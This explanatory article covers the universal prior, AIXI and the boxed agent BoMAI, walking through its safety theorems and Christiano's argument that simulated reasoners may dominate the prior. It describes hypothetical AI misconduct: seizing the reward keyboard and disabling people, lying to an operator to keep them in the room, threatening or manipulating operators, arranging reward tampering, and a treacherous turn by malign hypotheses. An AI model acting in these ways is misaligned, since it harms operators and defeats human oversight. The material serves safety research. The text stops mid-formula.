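# Malign hypotheses in the universal prior and the safety theorems of boxed agents

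## What are a universal prior and a boxed agent?

A universal prior assigns a starting probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, with higher probabilities for shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964 as part of a general theory of prediction. A boxed agent is an artificial agent designed to work in isolation and collect all its rewards before its actions can affect the outside world. In a small body of theoretical work on AI safety, researchers combine the two ideas to try to prove that a very capable learner would have no use for power over people. The learner is a mathematical idealisation that nobody could build, and the proofs concern its long-run behaviour.

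Such an agent might be in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent puts text on a screen, and the operator reads it and types in a score between 0 and 1. Given the record so far, the most probable hypothesis predicts that a certain message will earn a score close to 1, so the agent displays that message. But this hypothesis could be a program that simulates a civilisation. Its inhabitants might have worked out that someone uses their program for predictions, and they might want the operator to read that message. The agent would then have done what they wanted, even though it was only seeking a high score. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether this could happen and how it would affect the safety proof.

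### Prediction with programs

A Bayesian predictor begins with a list of hypotheses and gives each one a prior weight, its probability before any data come in. After every observation the predictor multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis had given to what then happened, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the rescaled figure is the posterior weight. For a hypothesis $\nu$ with prior weight $w(\nu)$, and data $h$ to which it gave probability $P_\nu(h)$,

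$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\,P_{\nu'}(h)}$$

The rule doesn't specify where the prior weights come from. Solomonoff included every program on the list and gave shorter ones more weight. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits in the shortest program for it. A hypothesis of description length $L$ gets a prior weight of about $2^{-L}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains the formula with coin flips. A universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, receives random bits as its input. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of $L$ bits is $2^{-L}$. The prior probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string.

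A toy case with three programs, whose lengths are invented, shows the arithmetic. The data are the bits 000.

| Program | Length | Weight before data | Weight after 000 | Prediction for the fourth bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 forever | 4 bits | 78% | 97% | 0 |
| B: print 0 and 1 in turn | 6 bits | 20% | 0% | none |
| C: print three 0s, then 1s forever | 9 bits | 2% | 3% | 1 |

The raw priors are 1/16, 1/64 and 1/512, which rescale to 32/41, 8/41 and 1/41. The first 0 doesn't change these weights, since all three programs predicted it. The second 0 eliminates B. A and C made the same predictions for the first three observations, so those observations can't distinguish them. The ratio between their weights stays at 32 to 1 because C is five bits longer. If the fourth bit is 1, A is eliminated and C holds all the weight.

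Most hypotheses of interest assign probabilities instead of making definite predictions, so their weight declines gradually. A program that treats every bit as a coin toss loses half its weight at each step relative to a program that predicts each bit correctly with certainty.

Solomonoff gave a strong reason to take this scheme seriously as an ideal. He proved that if the data come from any computable source, the predictor's expected squared errors, summed over all time, stay below a fixed limit. Hutter states the limit as about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$ times the description length of the source, or roughly 350 for a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities. But a limit on the total does not determine when the errors occur.

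Program length depends on the machine, so a hypothesis that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads an interpreter, so changing machines adds at most the interpreter's length to a program and shifts every weight by at most a constant factor. With enough data, this factor stops affecting the predictions, but it may be very large. A 100-bit interpreter allows a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. One could also pick a machine on which program C is shorter than program A, and the predictor would then expect a 1 after three 0s.

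The prior is also impossible to compute. To add up the weights behind a string, one has to know which programs will ever print it. A program that hasn't printed the string yet may still do so later, and no general procedure can identify all the programs that never will (this is Turing's halting problem). Running more programs for longer gives estimates that approach the true value from below, but one can't tell how close they are. Any real machine would have to use an approximation.

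### An agent that plans with a universal prior

A predictor only watches. A reinforcement learner also acts, and after each action it receives an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are world-models, programs that predict observations and rewards from past events and actions. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000 by joining Solomonoff's prior to decision theory. At step $k$ it chooses the action

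$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{\pi}\ \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V(\pi,q)$$

Here $q$ runs over all programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$. The plan $\pi$ begins with action $a$, and $V(\pi,q)$ is the total reward the agent would receive by following $\pi$ if $q$ were the real world. AIXI runs each possible plan against every such program, averages the rewards, giving shorter programs more weight, and performs the first action of the best plan. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) calls the averaging over programs "learning" and the search through plans "planning".

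AIXI is uncomputable because its prior is uncomputable. Hutter also described a version restricted to programs of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps of running time, but it needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps for each action, which is infeasible for any useful $l$. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, still treats universal AI of this sort as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence.

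### Why it would seize its reward

An unrestricted AIXI is a problem because it is so competent, as Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. Suppose that people reward the agent by pressing keys on a certain computer. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, so one of its world-models is that reward depends on which key is pressed on that computer. This model is true, so it will probably come to dominate the agent's beliefs. If the agent could then take control of the keyboard, and keep control by disabling anyone who might interfere, doing so would yield the highest reward for the rest of its existence. AIXI would find this course of action and carry it out, although its designers had hoped that it could earn reward only by doing the task.

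The argument assumes only that the agent maximises long-run reward, that its beliefs are accurate, and that a feasible takeover plan exists. It does not require malice or a faulty design. The last assumption is the one a sceptic can question, at least for a particular agent in a particular place. The worry is as old as the theory. Hutter remarked in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its human teachers to get more reward. He was less worried about direct tampering with the reward channel. He thought AIXI would probably resist it, as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering was unlikely to help it survive. This is weak reassurance against the later argument, because there the agent secures its survival before tampering.

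### What the box is for

One response is to let the agent keep maximizing reward but change what can earn it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes an agent called BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence". It runs in short episodes on a computer in a sealed room with an operator, and in each episode it maximizes only that episode's reward. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

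So the agent can influence the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator has left, when the rewards it is trying to maximize are already fixed. A plan to gain money, allies or control of the power grid would succeed too late to increase those rewards. This protection requires both the box and the limited horizon. An unboxed agent with short episodes might still reach its reward channel through the outside world before the episode ended, and a boxed agent with an unlimited horizon could use one operator to prepare a better future for itself.

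A boxed agent still has an incentive to please its operator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it gains from giving a convincing answer even if the answer is wrong. They think people can find and fix this fault by trial and error, which they could not do with a takeover.

### What the agent believes

The reasoning so far describes the agent's real situation, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs and has to learn what kind of room it is in. Two distinctions matter for what it learns.

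One concerns how the agent turns many hypotheses into one decision. AIXI uses the Bayes mixture, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their posterior weights. BoMAI plans each episode with only the MAP (maximum a posteriori) model, the world-model with the highest posterior weight. In the toy case above, a mixture predictor would give a 3% chance to a 1 as the fourth bit, while a MAP predictor would rule it out. The choice can also reverse a decision. Suppose world-model X has 40% of the weight and Y and Z have 30% each. X predicts a reward of 0.9 for a bold message, Y and Z predict 0.1 for it, and all three predict 0.5 for a cautious one. Under the mixture, the bold message has an expected reward of 0.42, so the agent sends the cautious one. A MAP agent uses only X's predictions and sends the bold one. The top hypothesis therefore fully determines a MAP agent's predictions,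 even with less than half of the weight, whereas a minor hypothesis still has a little influence on a mixture.

The other distinction is between on-policy predictions, which are about the actions the agent takes, and off-policy predictions, which are about the actions it does not take. Each action the agent takes tests its on-policy predictions, but its off-policy predictions may never be tested. Solomonoff's limit on errors carries over only to on-policy predictions. Hutter noted that for AIXI to choose well, its beliefs must become accurate about the alternatives as well as about the action it performs, and that in some relevant environments this does not happen. His starkest example is a world where the first action leads either to permanent reward or to permanent zero, with no indication beforehand of which action leads to which. The agent learns what its choice led to only when it is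 too late to change the outcome.

A false off-policy belief can even be self-perpetuating. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Jan Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which comes from a bad choice among universal priors. An agent with this prior is nearly sure that any departure from a fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. It therefore never departs from that policy and never gets the evidence that would correct the belief.

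The same problem arises for a boxed agent. Cohen and colleagues compare a world-model in which reward is the number the operator types with one in which it is the number stored in a memory cell of the computer, which someone might alter after the episode. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit every reward the agent has received. They make different predictions about what would happen if the agent persuaded the operator to arrange for such tampering later, and an agent that planned with the second model would have a reason to try. The safety theorem for BoMAI depends on a prior built to favour the first model.

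The discussion so far concerns what the agent wants and whether its model of the room gives it a reason to affect the world outside. What the hypotheses themselves do is a separate question. No designer writes or inspects them. The prior includes every program, and Bayes' rule favors short ones that have predicted well, but neither takes account of how a program produces its output. One program may predict the operator's scores with a simple model of a person in a room. Another may simulate an entire world in which goal-directed beings, or simulated reasoners, decide what the program outputs next. If they choose their predictions to influence whoever uses them, the hypothesis is malign. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that such hypotheses may hold much of the universal prior's weight. These reasoners have goals other than the operator's scores, and their plans may continue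 after the door opens.

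## What does the boxed agent's safety theorem prove?

The safety theorem for BoMAI concerns the single world-model that the agent uses to plan. Under an assumption about how much memory certain models need, there will almost certainly be an episode after which the agent's model predicts that nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect its reward for the current episode. Cohen and colleagues published the proof at the AI conference AAAI in 2020 and revised it for an engineering journal in 2021. Understanding the proof requires knowing how accurate the agent's predictions become and where they can stay wrong.

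### One episode

An operator enters the room and starts the episode, and the door locks. BoMAI then selects its MAP model:

$$\hat\nu^{(i)} \in \arg\max_{\nu}\ w(\nu \mid h_{<i})$$

Here $h_{<i}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before episode $i$. The agent keeps the selected model $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for the whole episode, and it follows the plan $\pi$ with the highest expected reward under that model:

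$$V^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}(h_{<i}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\ \middle|\ h_{<i}\right]$$

The sum covers only the $m$ timesteps of episode $i$, so a plan that gives up a little reward in that episode for a lot in the next scores lower than a plan that doesn't.

At each timestep the agent displays a message, and the operator replies with text and a reward. For tasks that a program can check, an automatic scorer could replace the operator. Cohen and colleagues include a person to widen the range of possible tasks and don't count this as a safety measure.

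If the door opens early, the agent loses the rewards for the remaining steps. In an episode of ten steps worth 0.8 each, it would lose 3.2 of a possible 8 if the door opened after the sixth step. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the operator in the room. Wei Dai, commenting on a draft of the paper in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), pointed out that this can give the agent a reason to answer falsely. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, the agent does better by answering no, because a "yes" would make the operator leave. Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving.

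The scheme requires that no information leave the room while the door is closed, and an appendix to the paper proposes a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box. Around it are a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and an outer concrete box inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves. If sensors detect a rise in pressure in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. The operator types by blocking laser beams that cross the glass. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford to build it. They also consider whether someone outside could follow the operator's movements through the neutrinos that a human body stops, and they dismiss the idea because a body stops only about one every few years.

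### When the mentor takes over

In some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all the actions, and BoMAI learns from what happens. Before each episode the agent works out how much it expects to learn from handing over control, and it explores with probability

$$p_{exp} = \min\{1,\ \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designers choose and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the expected information gain. This gain measures how far the agent's weights would move, both on world-models $\nu$ and on its guesses $\pi$ about how the mentor behaves:

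$$\mathrm{IG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\nu,\pi} w_{\text{after}}(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{w_{\text{after}}(\nu,\pi)}{w_{\text{before}}(\nu,\pi)}\right]$$

Suppose two hypotheses each have half the weight and a mentor's episode would settle which is true. The expected gain is then $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and with $\eta = 0.5$ the agent hands over control with probability 35%. If the weights were 99% and 1%, the expected gain would be 0.056 and the probability about 3%.

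Cohen uses a person to guide exploration because he considers automatic exploration dangerous in a world where some mistakes are permanent. He argues that an agent with unlimited curiosity would even try killing everyone, in case that was a hidden source of reward. BoMAI decides only when to explore, and the mentor chooses what to try.

### Four results about learning

Cohen and colleagues prove four theorems about what the agent learns. All of them assume that the true environment, $\mu$, is among the agent's world-models, and that the mentor's true policy, $\pi^h$, is among the policies it considers. The agent therefore has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives to it, which makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice. The prior must also have finite entropy, so the agent starts with limited uncertainty.

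Theorem 1 is about exploration, which becomes rare. The squares of the exploration probabilities, added up over all episodes, have a finite expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_{exp}(i)^2 \ \le\ \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)} \ <\ \infty$$

The proof uses a limit on how much the agent can learn to limit how much it explores. In each episode, the agent expects to gain at least the probability of exploring, $p_{exp}$, times the information it expects to gain if it explores. Since $p_{exp}$ is at most $\eta$ times that information gain, the agent expects to learn at least $p_{exp}^2/\eta$ per episode. It can't expect to learn more in total than the entropy of its prior, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, so this also limits the sum of $p_{exp}^2/\eta$ over all episodes. The limit holds on average over the worlds and mentors the agent considers. The true world and true mentor have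 weight $w(\mu)\,w(\pi^h)$ in that average, so dividing the limit by this weight gives a limit for the true world.

The bound may be enormous, with a factor of $2^{1000}$ if the share is $2^{-1000}$. A finite sum of squares also doesn't mean that the mentor ever finishes. If the exploration probabilities were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their squares would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of mentor episodes would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one mentor could serve many copies of the agent. People could also dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with the agent's performance, though they would then lose the guarantee of further improvement.

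Theorems 2 and 3 are about prediction. In the long run the MAP model assigns the right probabilities to whatever might happen in an episode, provided that the actions come from the mentor's policy $\pi^h$ (Theorem 2) or from the agent's own plan $\pi^*$ (Theorem 3). With probability 1,

$$\lim_{i\to\infty}\ \max_{\bar h_i}\ \left|\,P^{\pi}_{\mu}(\bar h_i \mid h_{<i}) - P^{\pi}_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}(\bar h_i \mid h_{<i})\,\right| = 0 \qquad \text{for } \pi=\pi^h \text{ and for } \pi=\pi^*$$

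where $\bar h_i$ stands for any possible course of episode $i$. For the agent's own plan, this follows from a theorem that Hutter proved in 2009: if the truth has some prior weight, the predictions of the MAP hypothesis converge on the truth.

The result for the mentor's policy needs more work, because the agent sees that policy less and less often. Suppose that the model and the truth still disagree by $\varepsilon$ about some possible course of an episode under the mentor. If the episode went that way, the agent's weights would shift noticeably, so the agent expects to learn something from exploring. Cohen and colleagues calculate that its exploration probability must then be at least

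$$\min\left\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\, z^3\, \varepsilon\left(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2\right\}$$

where $z$ is the lowest value that the posterior weight of the truth ever reaches. They show that $z$ is above zero with probability 1. Since Theorem 1 forces the exploration probability toward zero, disagreements of size $\varepsilon$ must stop at some point. But the agent can't calculate $z$ without knowing the truth, so a low exploration probability doesn't tell it how accurate it has become.

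Theorem 4 compares rewards. If $\pi^B$ is BoMAI's overall behaviour, including the episodes it hands to the mentor, then with probability 1

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\ \left[\,V^{\pi^B}_{\mu}(h_{<i}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<i})\,\right] \ \ge\ 0$$

The agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The agent follows the plan with the highest estimated reward under its model, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for the mentor's policy. Both estimates become accurate, so the same ranking holds in reality, up to an error that shrinks to zero. For example, if the estimates are 7.2 for the agent's plan and 6.9 for the mentor's policy, and each is off by at most 0.1, then the agent earns at least 7.1 and the mentor would earn at most 7.0.

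Cohen and colleagues call this result human-level intelligence. They expect the agent to go far beyond that level, because no person learns everything they could from their observations, but they present this as speculation.

### Why a correct causal diagram is not enough

These theorems cover what the agent does and what the mentor would do. The model can remain wrong forever about a course of action that neither of them takes. This is the safety problem, because the dangerous plans are ones that nobody has tried.

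Cohen and colleagues draw a causal diagram of the setup, in which the room and the outside world influence each other only between episodes. An action in episode 5 can therefore change the outside world in ways that affect the rewards of episode 6, but not those of episode 5. They call an agent in this position "properly unambitious".

The diagram describes the real room, however, and the agent plans with its model of the room. Cohen writes $\nu^\dagger$ for the troublesome memory-based model, in which reward is the number the computer stores, and $\nu^\star$ for the intended one, in which it is the number the operator gives. Since both fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the memory, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged:

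$$\frac{w(\nu^\dagger \mid h)}{w(\nu^\star \mid h)} = \frac{w(\nu^\dagger)}{w(\nu^\star)}$$

If $\nu^\dagger$ starts with more weight, it stays ahead, however much data the agent collects.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the operator would give a reward of 0.8 for an honest message and only 0.3 for a manipulative one. But the manipulative message would have a 90% chance of getting the operator to start some process, after leaving the room, that changes the stored reward to 1. Under $\nu^\star$, the honest message is worth 0.8 and the manipulative one 0.3. Under $\nu^\dagger$, the honest message is still worth 0.8, but the manipulative one is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.93$. An agent with this model therefore has a reason to influence the outside world, and it sends the manipulative message.

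Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave well. The data can't distinguish the two models, so the distinction has to come from the prior.

### A prior that penalises memory

The remedy is to penalise models like $\nu^\dagger$ for simulating the outside world at the wrong time. Each world-model in BoMAI's list is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows fixed rules and moves along tapes of symbols. One tape supplies the agent's actions, another supplies random bits, and the machine writes its predicted observations and rewards on a third. It also has two tapes for working memory, one unlimited and the other with only $\ell$ cells.

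The machine alternates between two phases. Between episodes, it can compute on the unlimited tape for as long as it needs, but it can't write output. The episode phase begins when the machine reads the first action of an episode. The machine can then write observations and rewards, but it can't move along the unlimited tape, so its working memory is now the $\ell$ cells. After $m$ actions, it returns to the phase between episodes.

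This suits the intended model. During the episode, it has to compute only what happens in the room, and finite memory is enough for that because the room has a finite number of possible states. It does not need to simulate the outside world until the operator has left. It then has unlimited time to compute what the operator does there and what state the room will be in when the next episode starts.

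The memory-based model can't wait. It has to output the rewards of the episode before the episode phase ends, but those rewards depend on what the operator does afterward. So it must simulate the walk out of the door and the tampering in advance, in the same $\ell$ cells that it uses for the room, and this should take more cells. The prior makes extra cells expensive:

$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell}) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0<\beta<1$$

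Here $\nu_k^{<\ell}$ is the model that machine $k$ computes with $\ell$ cells. With $\beta = 1/10$, three extra cells reduce a model's prior weight by a factor of a thousand. While the memory is intact, no data distinguish $\nu^\dagger$ from $\nu^\star$, so the disadvantage lasts.

The conference paper leaves open how the weight depends on the machine itself. In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues fill this gap:

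$$w(\nu_k^{<\ell}) \propto \frac{1}{S_k^2\, N_{S_k}}\ \beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S_k}$$

$S_k$ is the number of internal states of machine $k$, and $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states. The journal version defines the space of a model as $\ell + \log_2 S_k$ because a machine can also store information in its internal state, and doubling the number of states adds as much storage as one more cell of tape. Without the $\log_2 S_k$ term, a model could use a vast number of states to keep track of the outside world and avoid the $\beta$ penalty.

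Lemma 1 in the conference paper (Lemma 4 in the journal) states what the penalty achieves. Let $\mu$ be a perfectly accurate model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that from some episode onward the MAP model uses no more space than $\mu$:

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\ \inf_{\pi}\ P^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \mathrm{Space}(\hat\nu^{(i)}) \le \mathrm{Space}(\mu)\right] = 1$$

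Cohen and colleagues prove it by combining all the models that use more space than the true model, $\mu$, into one average model, $\rho$, whose prior weight is the sum of theirs. Whenever one of these heavy models has the highest posterior weight, $\rho$, which includes it, must also outweigh $\mu$. This requires the data to favour $\rho$ over $\mu$ by enough to overcome its lower prior. The chance that the data favour $\rho$ by a factor of $c$ or more infinitely often is at most $1/c$, so it's enough to choose $\beta$ small enough that $\mu$ starts with more than $c$ times the weight of $\rho$. For $c = 1000$, the chance that heavy models have the highest posterior weight infinitely often is below 0.1%.

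The papers do not recommend a value for $\beta$, and a rough calculation shows why one would be hard to choose. Suppose that the conference paper's prior is the product of $\beta^\ell$ and a weight $u_k$ for each machine, with the $u_k$ adding up to 1. Then the prior weight of $\mu$ is $u_\mu(1-\beta)/\beta$ times the combined weight of all the models that use more memory. This ratio exceeds $c$ only if $\beta$ is smaller than about $u_\mu/c$. If $u_\mu$ is $2^{-100}$ and $c$ is 1000, that bound is about $10^{-33}$, so every extra cell of memory would cut a model's weight by 33 orders of magnitude. The designers don't know which machine is the true one, so they don't know $u_\mu$ and could only guess how small $\beta$ should be.

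Making $\beta$ very small for safety also has a drawback, because it loosens the bound on exploration in Theorem 1. The prior penalizes the true model $\mu$ for its memory too, and the prior weight of $\mu$ appears in the bound's denominator. If $\mu$ needs a million cells and $\beta$ is $10^{-33}$, the bound contains a factor of $10^{33{,}000{,}000}$. The learning theorems still hold for any positive $\beta$, but a smaller $\beta$ pushes their guarantees even further into the future.

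### What counts as benign

Lemma 1 removes models that use too much memory. To turn this into a safety result, Cohen and colleagues must define the models they want to avoid and connect them to memory use.

Roughly, they want a benign world-model to be one in which the rewards of an episode don't depend on outside events that the actions of the same episode caused. Taken literally this makes no sense, because the reward in a model is the output of a computation, and events in the real world don't cause it. So they build the definition in steps:

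- A real-world feature $F$ is a quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the state of the world, such as the last reward the operator typed. It must have a value at least once between any two consecutive actions of the agent.
- A world-model $\nu$ models $F$ if, for every possible sequence of actions, the rewards in $\nu$ have exactly the same probabilities as the values of $F$ would have in the real world.
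- A world-model is benign if it models some feature $F$ whose values in episode $i$ are not causally descended from outside-world features that are themselves causally descended from the actions of episode $i$.

The definition is useful because, if $\nu$ models $F$, maximising reward in $\nu$ amounts to maximising $F$ in the real world. The intended model $\nu^\star$ is benign because the operator types the rewards before the door opens. The model $\nu^\dagger$ is not benign, because the feature it models is the content of a memory cell that the operator's later actions can change. Cohen and colleagues add in the journal version that a non-benign model may not correspond to anything recognisable in the world. The definition applies only to the rewards that a program outputs and places no condition on how the program computes them, including whether it simulates reasoners.

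A model is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after episode $i$ if its predictions about the whole future, given the agent's policy, are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. In their conference paper, Cohen and colleagues measured this distance with relative entropy, which also appears in the formula for information gain. They later switched to total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. This makes the definition match Hutter's 2009 theorem, which is about total variation.

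The paper assumes the link with memory and calls this the Space Requirements Assumption. Under this assumption, for small enough $\varepsilon$, with probability 1, and for every episode $i$, every non-benign world-model that is $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy after $i$ uses more space than $\mu$. Intuitively, any accurate model has to simulate the room, so one that also simulates the outside world during the episode needs extra memory. The difference in memory can be small, because a small enough $\beta$ can magnify it, but the assumption fails if even one accurate non-benign model uses as little memory as $\mu$, for example by representing something else more compactly.

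Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks with a public leaderboard. For each of ten tasks, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network, measured by its widest hidden layer, from the neural-network agents that scored above the overall median. Networks for larger tasks tended to be larger. The width was 8 for a pendulum task with three state variables and 400 for a walking robot with 24. But the relationship is loose. A harder version of the walking task also has 24 variables, and its network was 1,600 wide, while a car task with only two variables had a wider network than the pendulum task.

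This is weak evidence, because people choose the width of a network for many reasons and seldom look for the smallest one that works. The comparison is also between unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is about a room on its own and the same room plus part of the outside world. Cohen and colleagues name this as the next thing to test and do not claim to have settled the matter.

### The theorem and its proof

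Theorem 5, which they call Eventual Benignity, is the safety result:

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\ P^{\pi^B}_{\mu}\left[\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign}\right] = 1$$

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability approaches 1 that there is some episode after which BoMAI always plans with a benign world-model. The proof is short, because Lemma 1 and the assumption have already done most of the work. It considers all the infinite histories that the agent might live through, and it starts with three facts about them:

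1. With probability 1, the MAP model eventually becomes and remains $\varepsilon$-accurate on-policy. This is Hutter's convergence theorem again.
2. With probability 1, accurate non-benign models use more space than $\mu$. This is the assumption.
3. With a probability that approaches 1 as $\beta$ shrinks, the MAP model eventually uses no more space than $\mu$. This is Lemma 1.

Suppose all of this is true in some history, but the MAP model is still non-benign infinitely often. Then the model is non-benign in some episode late enough that it is also accurate and uses no more space than $\mu$. This contradicts the assumption that an accurate non-benign model uses more space than $\mu$. So in every such history the model is benign from some episode onward. Convergence and the assumption each hold with probability 1, so, apart from an event of probability 0, the theorem's conclusion can fail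 for a given $\beta$ only in histories where the conclusion of Lemma 1 fails. With $\beta$ chosen as in the lemma's proof, the probability of such a failure is below $1/c$.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem gives no estimate of $i_0$, the episode after which the agent is safe, and doesn't restrict what the agent does before then. That episode could be the tenth or the trillionth. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument about this early period. The mentor can repeatedly show the agent that opening the door ends its rewards. They expect the agent to learn this simple fact long before it knows enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans there, since it never observes that world directly. Cohen also wrote that he could not think of a plausible model that would be dangerous in the meantime, but that this shouldn't count for much because it had taken him months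 to notice $\nu^\dagger$.

Christiano questioned whether a theorem of this kind needed a special prior. His comment in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* was on a draft that used a different prior, but his objection concerns the limit and does not depend on the details. Whenever the agent acts on a plan to tamper with its memory, the bad model and the intended model predict different outcomes, and the bad model loses weight once the outcome is observed. This can happen only a finite number of times, so after some episode the agent never acts on such a plan again, whatever its prior. He thought that safety in the limit is easy to get if one assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong along the way.

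Cohen replied that an agent that became safe in this way would do so by trial and error with unsafe plans. He wanted a proof that the agent's untested predictions become harmless without anyone having to test them. Theorem 5 establishes more than Christiano's argument because it is about the agent's model and not only about its actions. An agent that kept $\nu^\dagger$ forever and never found a good opportunity to tamper would satisfy Christiano's conclusion but violate the theorem. Christiano is still right about the early episodes, because the theorem allows a finite number of tampering attempts before $i_0$, and a single successful one could be a disaster. The proof also assumes that the computer keeps running the algorithm correctly.

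Even after $i_0$, an agent that plans with a benign model would still manipulate the operator's mind if that led to a higher score, so Dai objected to the term "benign". Cohen then called the agent "unambitious" and reserved "benign" for the model. The agent might even threaten the operator by warning that something terrible will happen in the outside world unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this a more serious concern than wrong answers, but not an extreme danger. The threat isn't credible because the agent can affect the world only through what the operator does after leaving, and an operator who feels threatened can choose to do nothing.

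That reply holds only if the operator recognises the threat. If a message looks like ordinary advice, the operator may leave the room and follow it, and the consequences outside may be large. These consequences can occur even if the agent's model is benign, meaning that the agent did not choose the message to cause them.

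## Why might simulated reasoners hold much of the prior?

Even if the agent did not choose a message for its effects outside the room, simulated reasoners in its world-model may have. How likely this is depends first on how much weight malign hypotheses have. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", that if people used the universal prior for an important decision, simulated reasoners would probably control the largest part of the prior, perhaps by far.

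The argument is informal and rests on comparing description lengths. LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the discussion, has a page called *Malign Prior Arguments* for variations on the argument, including a 2018 clarification by Vlad Mikulik.

### From a short program to a false prediction

Suppose that people set up a camera, record its signal as a string of bits, and use the universal prior to predict the next bits. They will make economically important decisions with these predictions. Christiano's argument then has six steps:

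1. A very short program runs a large universe with simple laws. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine with two to four internal states would be enough. If the program runs for long enough, life probably appears somewhere and spreads, until goal-directed beings control most of that universe.
2. The program also needs a rule for turning events in its universe into output. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours, the rule could be to print the state of one particular cell at regular intervals.
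3. Some civilisations discover that their universe is a short program. They infer that their own behaviour affects the universal prior, and that they could influence anyone who makes decisions with it.
4. They work out which places in their universe would be simplest to read bits from, and they write there. They can write in many places at once, and they give up only a few small regions to do so.
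5. They study which other civilisations use the universal prior for important decisions, and they write out the data that those users will see. Programs that print this data keep their weight while inaccurate programs lose theirs.
6. At a moment that suits them, they write a false prediction. This is the treacherous turn, and it costs them weight once the users see what really happens.

Christiano expects some civilisations to keep predicting honestly forever, but he thinks most would have an agenda. Cohen disputes that the inhabitants could find the right places to write.

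Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), a restatement of Christiano's argument, that a hypothesis can switch from true to false predictions without being longer as a result. In the toy case of the three programs, the switch adds length because it is written into the program. Here the program contains only the laws of a universe and a readout rule, and the inhabitants think of the strategy themselves. The hypothesis still loses some probability, since not every civilisation would adopt that strategy.

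Solomonoff's limit on errors also does not rule out a treacherous turn. The limit allows many errors when the source takes thousands of bits to describe, and the reasoners may need only one error.

### What each hypothesis costs in bits

Mikulik calls the ordinary explanation of a string its "intended generator". For the camera, this is a program that simulates our universe and reads off the camera's signal. Its description length has two parts:

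$$L_{\text{intended}} = \text{physics} + \text{pointer}$$

The pointer accounts for most of the program's length. Cameras aren't part of the laws of physics, so the program has to single out the Earth, then one device on it, and then specify how the device's internal state becomes bits and when the recording starts. Christiano expects the total to be much smaller than the length of existing compression software, but large enough that a rival program could be shorter.

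A malign hypothesis has a different list of costs:

$$L_{\text{malign}} = \text{simpler physics} + \text{readout} + \text{attempt} + \text{target}$$

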